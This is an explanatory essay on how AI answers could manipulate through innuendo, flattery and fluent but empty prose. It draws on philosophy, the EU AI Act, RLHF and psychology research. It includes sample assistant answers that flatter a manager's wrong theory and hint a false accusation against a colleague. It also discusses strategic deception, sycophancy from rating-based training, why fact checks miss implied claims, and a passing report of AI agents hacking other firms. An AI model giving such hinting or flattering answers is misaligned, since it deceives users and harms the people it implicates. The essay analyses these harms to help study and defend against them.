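# How AI answers could persuade by innuendo and by bypassing critical thinking, and why people may not notice

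## What non-rational persuasion is

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Some persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and weigh. Non-rational persuasion uses other means, such as a hint, a compliment, or prose so smooth that readers mistake it for an explanation. This matters for artificial intelligence because large language models, the systems behind chatbots and assistants, now answer questions for a great many people, and developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers. People could therefore believe an answer and rate it highly without having good grounds for either.

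Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant why sales fell by 12 per cent last quarter. They fell mainly because two large customers in the northern region cancelled their orders after a price rise in March. A colleague named Dana took over the northern accounts in April and has run them well. The manager has wrongly suggested that the company's new website is to blame. Here are four answers the assistant might give.

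- Checkable: "Two northern customers account for nine of the twelve points. Both cancelled after the March price rise and gave the price as their reason. Their emails and the order records are in the sales folder."
- Hinting: "Northern sales held steady until the spring. Dana took over those accounts in April."
- Smooth: "Sales declined as softer demand and shifting market conditions weakened momentum across the quarter."
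- Flattering: "You were right about the website. It takes real commercial instinct to spot that so early, and the timing fits."

Only the checkable answer gives the manager something to test. Both sentences of the hinting answer are true, and the manager infers the accusation against Dana, which neither sentence states. The smooth answer repeats in longer words that sales fell. The flattering answer repeats the manager's own theory and adds a compliment.

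### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper largely from Google DeepMind, uses "persuasion" to mean any influence on a belief or action that the person could at least in theory resist. This includes both honest argument and manipulation, but not coercion, which works through threats or other irresistible incentives.

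Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. The broad sense is more convenient for experiments because a system instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix sound arguments with tricks, as Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in their review of the field, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. A measured shift in opinion does not show which of the two caused it.

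Deception means inducing a false belief. The flattering answer does this most obviously, because it encourages the manager to believe that the website caused the fall in sales, when it did not. The hinting answer can deceive without containing a false sentence. The smooth answer may leave the manager with no false belief about sales, only a false belief about how well they now understand them.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses, exploits or misleads a person's reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation, as do Jones and Bergen. Someone can also manipulate a friend without planting any false belief, by playing on the friend's emotions to get them to act.

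Non-rational persuasion includes more than manipulation. Graphic pictures of the damage from smoking can influence a smoker who learns nothing new from them. A person who dresses up for a job interview gives the employer very little evidence of what they are like on an ordinary day. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; March 2026 version) gives both as examples of influence that doesn't work through reasons but that hardly anyone would call manipulative. A definition of manipulation therefore has to identify what is wrong with the hint about Dana without also condemning the interview suit, which has turned out to be hard.

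### Three accounts of manipulation and their counterexamples

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. This fits the hinting answer, and also the smooth answer if the manager mistakes easy reading for insight. But people ordinarily call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative too, even though they are visible. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, for example, hides neither the method nor the aim. Gregory Whitfield revises the definition so that manipulators need only keep their intentions deniable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this solves the problem, because nagging does not seem to depend on deniability. Deniability does describe innuendo rather well, though.

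A different tradition holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers subliminal advertising (if it worked as people imagine) and almost nothing else. The manager who reads the hint about Dana is reasoning when they compare two dates, infer a connection and draw a conclusion. Philosophers can broaden the account to include any non-rational influence, but then wearing the suit to the interview also counts as manipulation.

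A deeper objection is that manipulation can work through good reasons. Moti Gorin argues that manipulation "deliberately fails to track reasons" and need not bypass or subvert the target's rationality. Suppose a software vendor has built the assistant to push its customers towards price cuts, by whatever means works on each manager. This manager responds to evidence, so the assistant produces the checkable answer, word for word. The reasons are good and the manager weighs them properly, but the assistant would have produced the hint about Dana if the hint had worked better. Claudia Mills describes the manipulator as interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and the vendor's design fits that description.

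Whether the manager has been manipulated is debatable, since they end up with a true belief and hold it for good reasons. If this counts as manipulation, people cannot tell whether an answer is manipulative just by reading it, however carefully. They would have to know how the system selects answers across many cases.

Robert Noggle's 1996 account concerns what happens in the target's mind. Beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and manipulation is the attempt to make someone fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something less relevant, and an emotion if it does not fit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello in all of these ways. Of the three accounts, this one seems to explain the sales answers best. The hint produces unwarranted suspicion and draws attention to the wrong month's events, the smooth answer produces unearned confidence,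 and the flattery adds misplaced pride to a false belief.

Pressure is the counterexample to accounts like Noggle's, which philosophers call the trickery view. Someone who threatens to end a friendship unless they get their way may induce no false belief and no unfitting emotion. The target sees the situation accurately and gives in. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk grants that the trickery view avoids the counterexamples that badly weakened the hidden influence and bypassing views, but argues that it fails anyway. He later proposed that manipulators are careless, in that they influence people while disregarding whether their method reveals reasons to the target. That would cover both the software vendor and nagging.

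Some philosophers have given up on a strict definition of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen treats it as a cluster of features that cases share to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompts the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. With AI answers, that feature is usually easy to identify. In the manager's case, the new belief rests on something other than evidence they could check.

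### Whether manipulation requires intent

Some philosophers argue that people can manipulate others without consciously intending to, although the word usually implies intent in everyday use. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to aim at getting another person to do something while being reckless about the means, and that manipulators need not be aware of having this aim. In Kate Manne's example, a woman named Joan sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, which makes them feel guilty. Joan manipulates them without consciously meaning to.

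AI systems are a harder case because researchers dispute whether they have intentions. Jones and Bergen report that some philosophers think language models have the right kind of causal and historical connection to the world to have beliefs or intentions about it. They report that others think the models learn patterns in the form of language and lack the contact with meaning that beliefs and intentions require.

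The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries many versions of a website's interface and keeps whichever version raises purchases or votes. The algorithm could easily settle on a version that would count as manipulative if a human designer had chosen it. One could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and conclude that the algorithm manipulates nobody. As a compromise, some authors speak of manipulation in a looser sense, or of "manipulation-like" influence. Two other compromises are to apply Klenk's carelessness test directly to the technology, which might work, or to trace the fault to designers who took too little care.

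A strict intent requirement has an odd result in the sales case. The two sentences about Dana count as manipulation if a jealous colleague sends them to the manager, but not if the assistant outputs them with the same effect on the manager and on Dana's career. To measure how answers affect readers, it seems better to leave intent out and look at the method and the effect. When assigning blame, it makes sense to look at the developers, who decided what to reward and how much to check.

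If we ignored intent altogether, we would lose the useful distinction between a system that is simply wrong and one that misleads when doing so is rewarded. Jones and Bergen keep this distinction by defining "strategic deception" through behaviour. A system deceives strategically if it can produce true output when rewards or instructions favour truth, but selectively produces misleading output when they favour that. One could test the assistant for this, without a theory of machine minds, by asking the sales question under two sets of instructions, one favouring accuracy and the other favouring agreement with the manager. If the website theory appears only under the second set, the deception is strategic in their sense. If it appears under both, the assistant is more likely to be simply wrong.

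### Google DeepMind's distinction and the EU's rule

El-Sayed and colleagues define two kinds of AI output that are likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviours, beliefs or preferences. Rationally persuasive output does this by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output does it by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They mention the sender's intent when discussing rational persuasion in general, but not in either of these working definitions.

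They also separate process harm, or damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, from outcome harm, or the bad results that follow. On their view, manipulation always involves process harm, even if things turn out well. Rational persuasion can still lead to bad outcomes. For example, a person with good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal may not know about the child's allergy. Arguments in technical language that the audience cannot follow do not count as rational persuasion; they amount to "manipulation masked as rational persuasion". So the checkable sales answer would no longer count as rational persuasion if the assistant gave it as a table of regression coefficients to a manager who knows no statistics.

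The paper acknowledges that real conversations mix rational and non-rational persuasion. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence and shame a client about their body in the same session.

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, draws a much narrower line. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of the ban by a policy group, lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

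1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

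There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

The words "or the effect" mean that the ban can apply without any intention to manipulate. The original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour, and legislators widened it. The word "purposefully" in the second condition seems to require intention, but according to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission reads it as covering techniques that are designed to influence behaviour or "objectively aim" to do so, with a possible exception for incidental manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the exception depends on the provider having taken appropriate preventive measures. A developer whose model regularly produced damaging hints could probably not avoid the ban by showing that nobody had planned them.

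The EU rule in Article 5(1)(a) is narrower than the DeepMind definition, mainly because it requires serious harm as well as a bad process of persuasion. Under the DeepMind definition, the hinting, smooth and flattering answers could all be manipulative, because a likely effect on the manager's decision-making is enough. Under Article 5(1)(a), the smooth answer is almost certainly lawful, since it does little harm to anyone. The flattering answer might breach the rule if it led to a ruinous website rebuild. The hinting answer might breach it if the manager dismissed Dana, because harm to "another person" counts, but a court would first have to decide that two true sentences had materially distorted the manager's behaviour.

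The ban also excludes ordinary persuasion and ordinary mistakes. *Recital 29* of the Act, part of its explanatory preamble, exempts common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that emotional appeals fall outside the ban if they are transparent and accurate. So does misleading output from hallucination, a model's tendency to produce plausible falsehoods, as long as the provider has warned users about it. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* calls for a narrow reading because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Still, the guidelines include a general-purpose chatbot among their examples and call for its provider to build in proportionate safeguards before release.

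The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, which lists harmful manipulation and deception first among nine prohibited practices. It does not seem to have been tested publicly. An earlier post in the Future of Privacy Forum series reports that about a year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced action on any prohibited practice. Sources differ on when authorities could begin to enforce the ban. The same post gives 2 August 2025, while International Business Times UK's *Chatbots Must Now Confess They're AI and Deepfakes Need Labels*, citing the Commission's service desk, gives 2 August 2026.

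The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models since that later date. Providers of the most advanced models must also address harmful manipulation as a large-scale risk, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That duty may matter more for everyday answers than the ban does, since it applies to the model and doesn't require a particular victim. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covers an investigation into AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked other firms, rather than into manipulation. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers even those incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

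### How ratings become training

A language model first learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a later stage in which developers use people's judgements to change which answers the model tends to give. In its standard form it goes like this:

1. The model produces two or more answers to the same question.
2. Raters, the people whose scores developers use for training or evaluation, mark the answer they prefer.
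3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. It assigns each answer a number.
4. Developers adjust the original model so that answers with higher predicted scores become more likely.

The reward model scores answers in place of human raters because training may require scores for far more answers than raters could read.

The usual formula for the third step is short. If the reward model assigns the scores r(A) and r(B) to two answers, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

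P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the flattering sales answer scores 2 and the checkable answer scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the flattering one is about 73 per cent. If raters choose it less often than that, training pushes the two scores closer together.

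In the fourth step, developers usually maximise the average score minus a penalty that grows as the model's answers differ more from those it gave before this step. They include the penalty because a reward model learns from a limited set of answers, and its predictions are less trustworthy for answers unlike those.

Neither step uses the order records, so accuracy can enter only through the raters. Their preferences carry information about what happened to sales if they check the records before choosing; otherwise they reflect whatever else the raters responded to. Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that reinforcement learning could train models to exploit weaknesses in people's epistemic vigilance, the checks people apply to a message and its source before believing it. El-Sayed and colleagues link RLHF to false confidence and to sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the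 expense of accuracy.

### Correct, understood, apparently understood, and rated helpful

A reader can rate an answer highly even if it was wrong or taught them nothing, so ratings, correctness and learning should each be measured separately.

Whether an answer is correct depends on the order records and the customers' emails. The manager understands it if they can do things like predict how northern orders would respond to a price cut, or notice if someone altered the explanation so that it no longer made sense. We find out whether the manager feels that they understand by asking them. A helpfulness rating is the score that the manager, or a paid rater who has never seen the company, gives the answer for whatever reason.

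Whether an answer is correct, whether the reader understands it, whether the reader feels they understand it, and how highly it is rated can all vary separately. The regression table is correct, but the manager does not understand it. The manager could understand a clear but false story about a rival's new product well enough to explain it to the board. The smooth answer may leave a feeling of understanding when it contains almost nothing to understand. The manager might rate the flattering answer highly, while a rater with the sales folder open might rate the same answer poorly.

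Of the four, only the rating reaches the reward model in RLHF, so correctness and understanding can affect training only by affecting the rating.

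## How innuendo conveys claims without stating them

Readers infer much that a text doesn't state, and they are usually right. If someone invites a colleague to lunch and the colleague replies, "I have a call at noon", both understand that the answer is no. The philosopher Paul Grice used the term "implicature" for a meaning that a listener infers from a speaker's words by assuming the speaker is being cooperative. Innuendo relies on the same kind of inference to convey something damaging, which the speaker can later deny having said.

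### From two true sentences to a false accusation

Grice proposed that people in conversation follow, or at least appear to follow, a cooperative principle of contributing what the purpose of the conversation calls for at that point. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) summarises the principle and its four maxims. Speakers should give enough information but not too much (quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation) and be clear (manner). When a remark seems to break a maxim, listeners look for an unstated meaning that would make it cooperative.

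In the sales example, the manager asked why sales had fallen, and the assistant answered: "Northern sales held steady until the spring. Dana took over those accounts in April." The manager can get from there to "Dana caused the fall" in six steps:

1. The question was about a cause, and neither sentence gives one.
2. Read literally, the sentence about Dana is a staffing note, which would be irrelevant.
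3. The assistant is supposed to be answering the question, so the staffing change must have something to do with the fall.
4. The obvious connection is causal, since sales were steady before the change and fell around the time of it.
5. If the assistant had a better explanation, it would have given that instead.
6. So Dana caused the fall, and the assistant has put it tactfully.

Each of these steps is understandable, but the reasoning goes wrong at step 5 because the assistant left out the emails about the March price rise, which were in the sales folder. The manager relied on the assistant to be cooperative, as people have to do most of the time.

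Speakers can cancel an implicature. The assistant could add "though the handover had nothing to do with it" without contradicting itself, which it could not do if it had stated that Dana caused the fall. Because an implicature can be cancelled, a speaker can also deny a hint afterwards.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, a later alternative to Grice's, explains why the manager settles on this reading so quickly. On their account, a remark is more relevant the more it affects the listener's thoughts and the less effort it takes to interpret. The reading "Dana caused it" affects the manager's thoughts a lot and takes almost no effort to reach.

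Grice's theory is about what speakers mean, but the manager can draw this inference even if a language model can't mean anything. The manager only has to assume that the assistant is trying to answer the question.

### Presuppositions, questions, juxtaposition and vague sources

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted rather than asserts. Suppose the assistant had written, "Dana's mishandling of the northern accounts makes this quarter hard to compare with the last one." The main claim is that the two quarters are hard to compare, but to follow it, the manager has to accept for the moment that Dana mishandled the accounts. Even the reply "No, they're easy to compare" takes the mishandling for granted. A presupposition is harder to disown than an implicature, since the assistant could not go on to say that Dana had handled the accounts well without contradicting itself.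 The manager accepts the presupposition mainly because they are thinking about the comparison.

Questions can carry presuppositions too, as in "When did Dana's problems with the northern accounts start?" But a question can also do damage without presupposing anything false. "Did Dana lose us those customers?" leaves yes and no equally open, but Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, explain why such a question is not neutral in practice. People who overhear a leading question infer that the questioner has some basis for asking, because questioners usually do, and so they treat the question itself as evidence. The answers can also mislead them, because respondents try to cooperate with the questioner. If someone asked Dana what she had found hardest about the handover, she would probably think of something.

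Selective juxtaposition means placing facts side by side so that readers connect them. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation*, by Tay, Hurlstone and colleagues, includes an example from an experiment on attitudes to fair trade. The writer of a mock article mentions an acquaintance who became an executive at a fair-trade intermediary and has since bought a few houses and a beachfront property. Readers look for a reason the job and the houses are mentioned together, and infer that middlemen are pocketing the money meant for farmers, though the acquaintance may have paid for them with an inheritance. The hinting sales answer works the same way, and it depends on an omission. Adding "Northern prices rose in March" between the assistant's two sentences would have made the case against Dana look much weaker.

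With vague attribution, the speaker reports a claim without saying whose it is. "Some people on the team have raised concerns about the handover" is true if two of them complained casually. The manager reasons that the assistant wouldn't pass on worthless concerns, that people on the team are well placed to know, and that a cooperative speaker would have said so if those people merely wanted Dana's job. The manager can then easily conclude that something went wrong with the handover. But the assistant has asserted only that the concerns exist, and the manager doesn't know whom to ask about them.

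### Why speakers hint

Pinker, Nowak and Lee, in *The logic of indirect speech* (2008), argue that hinting makes sense when speakers don't know whether the hearer will cooperate, even though it takes longer than speaking plainly and the hearer may miss the point. Their simplest case is a driver who has run a red light and doesn't know whether the police officer is corrupt. The driver can say nothing, openly offer a $50 bribe, or hint at one by suggesting that it might be best to "take care of it here".

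| Driver's choice | Corrupt officer | Honest officer |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Ticket | Ticket |
| Offers a bribe openly | Goes free | Arrest |
| Hints at a bribe | Goes free | Ticket |

Both officers understand the hint. The corrupt one accepts the bribe, while the honest one could not prove attempted bribery in court and just writes the ticket.

Pinker and colleagues turn this into a small model. Let q be the share of officers who are honest, and let c₀, c₁ and c₂ be the costs of the bribe, the ticket and an arrest, in rising order. Let d be how direct the driver's remark is. L_h(d) is the probability that an honest officer treats the remark as a bribe and makes an arrest, and L_c(d) is the probability that a corrupt one accepts it. The driver's expected cost is

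y = q[c₂L_h(d) + c₁(1 − L_h(d))] + (1 − q)[c₀L_c(d) + c₁(1 − L_c(d))].

Suppose that corrupt officers respond to any remark above a low threshold of directness, and honest officers only to remarks above a higher one. Let c₀ be the cost of the bribe, c₁ the cost of the ticket, c₂ the cost of an arrest and q the share of officers who are honest. The driver's expected cost is then c₁ for a remark below both thresholds, qc₁ + (1 − q)c₀ for a remark between them, and qc₂ + (1 − q)c₀ for a remark above both. If the bribe costs $50, the ticket costs $200, an arrest is as bad as losing $5,000 and half the officers are honest, the expected cost is $200 for silence, $125 for a hint and $2,525 for an open offer. With these thresholds, the hint has the lowest expected cost for any mixture of honest and corrupt officers, because it costs less than silence when the officer is corrupt and less than an open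 offer when the officer is honest.

The result depends on the gap between the thresholds. If both kinds of officer responded to directness in the same linear way, hinting would never be the best choice. The driver should then say nothing if the share of honest officers is above a cutoff and offer the bribe openly if it is below. The cutoff is (c₁ − c₀)/(c₂ − c₀), or about 3 per cent with these numbers. Pinker and colleagues think the thresholds differ in real life, because innocent drivers sometimes make the same ambiguous remarks and an officer who arrests one of them risks a charge of false arrest.

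A colleague who wants Dana's job has a similar incentive to hint. A manager who already doubts Dana will pick up the hint, while one who trusts her will see only a couple of dates. An AI system could have a similar incentive, even without wanting anything, if the people who score its answers penalise false statements more reliably than false hints.

People also hint when no court or employer is involved. Pinker and colleagues describe a restaurant critic who had to bribe his way to a table for a magazine article. He was so anxious that he used lines like "I was wondering if you might have a cancellation". In their account, language both conveys information and negotiates the relationship between two people. An open bribe treats the maître d's authority as something for sale, and if he refuses, both people feel awkward. Lee and Pinker develop this idea in *Rationales for Indirect Speech* (2010),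 with emotional penalties in place of legal ones.

In other cases, both people know exactly what the speaker means. Pinker and colleagues argue that even then, an explicit statement adds common knowledge, in which each person knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. After a hint, both can carry on as if nothing had happened.

### How much protection deniability gives

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp described insinuation in 2018 as "off-record" communication, with the main point left unstated. On her account, insinuators mean the claim and want the hearer to understand it, but they avoid adding it to the common ground, which is what everyone in the conversation openly treats as accepted. A speaker can therefore deny an insinuation even when everyone involved understood it and knows that the denial is false.

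Schlombs, in *Is Speaker-Meaning without Common Ground Uptake Possible?*, raises a puzzle for this view: how can speakers intend their audience to believe something while also intending to keep it out of the common ground? One possible answer is that belief depends on what the hearer privately concludes, whereas the common ground depends on what both people are prepared to act on openly. That would also explain why insinuations are awkward to challenge. A manager who asks "Are you saying Dana lost us those customers?" is the first person to say it aloud, so the colleague who hinted at it can look shocked.

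Deniability protects speakers less than it may seem to, though, because hearers hold them responsible for what they imply and don't need proof beyond reasonable doubt to do so. If a colleague answers a question about falling sales by mentioning Dana's start date, the manager can fairly conclude that the colleague was blaming Dana, even if the colleague later denies it. Camp thinks insinuators are committed to what they insinuate, though some philosophers have held that they are not. Under defamation law, a damaging meaning can also arise from omission, implication or innuendo, as well as from the plain meaning of a statement.

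These replies seem right about people who notice the hint. They help less if the manager thinks they reached the conclusion "Dana caused it" on their own, because then they see no speaker to blame for the claim. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens.

### Leading questions and incriminating headlines

The best-known experiments concern eyewitnesses. In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, Loftus (1975) showed students short films and then asked them questions, some of which contained a false assumption. In one experiment, 150 students watched a film of a car accident. Loftus asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn while traveling along the country road", although the film showed no barn. She asked the other half the same question without mentioning the barn. A week later, 17.3 per cent of the first group said they had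 seen a barn, compared with 2.7 per cent of the second.

To test whether mentioning a barn was enough to mislead people, without presupposing that there was one, Loftus showed another 150 students a film shot from inside a car. One group answered questions that presupposed things that weren't in the film, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A second group was asked about the same things directly, as in "Did you see a school bus in the film?" A third group got neither kind of question. Loftus mixed the key questions with 40 others so that the students would be less likely to notice anything odd. A week later, all three groups answered the direct questions. On average, 29.2 per cent of the presupposition group said they had seen the missing items, compared with 15.6 per cent of the direct-question group and 8.4 per cent of the third group. Presupposing an item therefore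 had a larger effect than only mentioning it, although about seven in ten of the presupposition group's answers were still correct.

The wording of a question also changed the numbers people remembered. Forty students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class. Loftus then asked some of them whether the leader of the "four" demonstrators was male, and asked the others about the leader of the "twelve". A week later, the students asked about "four" recalled 6.40 demonstrators on average, and those asked about "twelve" recalled 8.85. Few of them repeated the number from the question, and the difference remained when Loftus excluded those who did.

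In a follow-up, *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978), 1,242 people saw slides of a car hitting a pedestrian. Misleading information afterwards made their answers less accurate, even when they only had to choose between two options. This makes it harder to attribute the effect to a general willingness to say yes.

Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory*, thought that these results depended on participants not knowing who had written the leading questions. A real witness would know who was asking and could guess why. They showed 106 students slides of an accident and gave some of them leading questions about objects that were not in the slides. Two days later, students who had not been told where the questions came from reported seeing an average of 0.94 of the four missing objects, compared with 0.43 for students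 who had read no leading questions. Students who had been told that the questions came from the lawyer for the driver at fault reported 0.54, not significantly different from the students with no leading questions.

They repeated the test on 111 high-school students, this time putting the false details in a written account of the accident. On average, students reported 1.11 of three objects that weren't there if they thought a bystander had given the account, 0.78 if they thought the driver at fault had given it, and 0.58 if the account left out the false details. The groups were small, so the test could have missed a modest effect of the driver's account. Still, people can discount a presupposition when they see a reason for the speaker to mislead them.

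In 1981 Daniel Wegner and colleagues studied whether newspaper headlines could damage someone's reputation by only asking about wrongdoing or denying it. These headlines persuaded readers less than direct accusations did, but they still left a negative impression, even when the source had low credibility. This does not necessarily contradict Dodd and Bradshaw, because a disreputable newspaper may still have heard something, while the guilty driver's lawyer has an obvious reason to lie about bushes blocking the view.

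Later research on news is consistent with Wegner's. Benjamin Lyons, Vittorio Merola and Jason Reifler tested about 1,000 people and found that implication alone could significantly increase belief in false claims, according to *Innuendo and pointing suspicion in news coverage can fuel conspiracy theories* (2018), a news release about their conference presentation. Juxtaposition also affects readers, who think less of a politician who has suddenly resigned if the report links the resignation to an ongoing scandal investigation. In an experiment described in Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, Ullrich Ecker's team gave 47 students made-up crime reports, each with a photo of someone involved, such as the victim or the prosecutor. The headline, which sometimes referred to someone not pictured, affected how positively the students felt about the person in the photo.

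The effect of innuendo in an AI answer depends a lot on whether readers see the assistant as neutral or as arguing for someone's interests. A manager has reason to be suspicious if she knows that a software vendor built the assistant to push price cuts, but if she thinks it is a neutral tool, she is more like the students whose questions had no author.

### Whether readers check inferred claims less carefully

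The evidence is mixed on whether hints persuade better than statements. If they do, it may be because readers don't argue with their own conclusions.

The strongest support comes from *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (Rich and Zaragoza, 2016). Participants read about a jewellery theft from the home of a couple who were on holiday. Some read that police suspected the couple's son. Others read only that the couple had asked their son to check on the house. Without a correction, the two groups relied about equally on the son's guilt when they answered questions about the story. Other participants in each group also learned that the son had been out of town. This correction reduced suspicion of the son in both groups, but much less among those who had inferred his guilt. The difference remained when the correction added that police had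 caught the real thief. It did not seem to arise because those who had inferred the son's guilt believed the correction less.

One explanation is that people who infer a cause themselves use it to connect the rest of the story, so accepting a correction means revising more of the story. They may also fail to notice that the correction conflicts with something they inferred rather than were told. Reynolds (2020) notes in *Why Does Misinformation Persist?* that the mechanism remains speculative.

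Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Some misinformation is more easily countered*, tried to replicate the result with two different stories. In one, a warehouse burned down, and the report either mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in the storeroom or added that investigators blamed carelessly stored flammable liquids. Before any correction, readers referred to the false cause more often if the report had stated it. The implied version resisted correction more, as Rich and Zaragoza would have predicted. In the other story, about a van crash, corrections worked well for both versions. The analysis covered 115 people spread over eight groups, one with only 11 people, so neither finding about corrections is very secure.

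Tay and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 735 participants and their article on fair trade. One version only insinuated that middlemen took the money, while another said so outright. The researchers had predicted that the implied version would be harder to counteract, but participants tended to rely more on the explicit version, whether or not they received a correction or an advance warning.

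A hint therefore does not seem to persuade better than a plain statement in general, and it often persuades less. Hinted claims may be harder to correct in some stories, but that doesn't mean people scrutinize them less in the first place. Rich and Zaragoza measured what people did after a correction, not whether they had tried to check the claim when they first inferred it.

There is better support for the more modest claim that people often lose track of whether they read something or inferred it. An experiment with mock courtroom testimony compared a witness who said "I rang the burglar alarm" with one who said "I ran up to the burglar alarm". In both cases, listeners generally remembered the witness saying that he had rung the alarm, even when the experimenters had specifically warned them about this mistake. If the manager makes the same mistake, they will remember the assistant saying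 that Dana lost those accounts when it only hinted at this. A hint can do harm even if it is slightly less persuasive than a statement, because it is much harder to catch.

### Why a fact check can miss the hint

A careful fact-checker who goes through the hinting answer sentence by sentence would find both sentences true and never check the false claim, because neither sentence states it. The sales records show that northern sales held steady until the spring, and the personnel file shows that Dana took over in April. Asking for more citations would not help, since the assistant could link both records.

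To catch the hint, the checker has to write down what a reader would conclude and check that too. Software has had trouble with this. Many automated fact-checking systems use natural language inference, which means deciding whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called T5-XXL separately on each of four standard datasets for this task and tested how well it recognised implied claims. Depending on the dataset, the model recognised 91 to 98 per cent of the claims that followed directly from a text's wording, but only 50 to 71 per cent of the implied ones. For three of the four datasets, it did barely better than a coin toss on the implied claims.

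This is partly because the datasets contain few implied statements. Havaldar and colleagues estimate that only about 4 to 16 per cent of the supported statements in them are implied. This part of the problem looks fixable. When the researchers trained the model on a new dataset with many implied statements, it could tell implied from explicit ones with 97.3 per cent accuracy. T5-XXL is also an old model, and the best current ones would probably do better even without special training.

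It is harder to decide which implications should count as claims the answer makes. The new dataset defines an implied claim as one that a reader can properly infer from the text, but innuendo often suggests more than the text supports. The two sentences about Dana do not support the conclusion that she lost the customers, so a checker trained on that definition could correctly label the accusation as unsupported and then let the answer through. A checker that flagged everything a suspicious reader might infer would also flag a harmless staffing update as an attack on Dana.

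### How well language models handle implied meaning

Language models interpret implied meaning fairly well in some tests and clearly worse than people in others. Sato and colleagues gave several models 520 multiple-choice questions about irony, metaphor, indirect requests, polite lies and remarks that break Grice's maxims. Adding a short summary of Grice's theory to the prompt raised every model's score, by up to 9.6 percentage points. With theory prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored higher than people had in earlier research. For larger models, just naming the theory raised scores by around 1 to 3 per cent, which suggests that they had already learned something about it but needed prompting to use it.

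In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) made a harder test by keeping a question fixed and changing the situation around it. "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a father says it to a daughter who is playing video games, but a confession when a panicked student says it to her classmates. Models had to choose the right meaning from five options. On 400 difficult items, people averaged 88 per cent. The paper's results table shows the twelve models scoring between 45 and 67 per cent with the standard prompt. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65 per cent and GPT-5 scored 62 per cent. The paper's introduction, however, gives a best score of 76 per cent, for GPT-4o. Arai and Ren chose the difficult items partly because models and people disagreed about them, which lowers the models' scores, and newer models have come out since.

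The models often make mistakes by reading too much into a remark. In one item, an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." A model that checks answers for innuendo could therefore raise false alarms as well as miss real hints.

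Models seem to be better at producing implied meaning than at recovering it. For their test, Arai and Ren gave GPT-4o a question and an intention, and asked it to write a situation in which the question would convey that intention. They then checked whether people picked out the intended meaning. Agreement was close to 90 per cent for insults and rhetorical remarks, and lower for offers and requests. This doesn't mean that models hint when nobody asks them to, but training could draw on this ability, and an assistant that can write a hint may not recognise it when asked to review its own answer.

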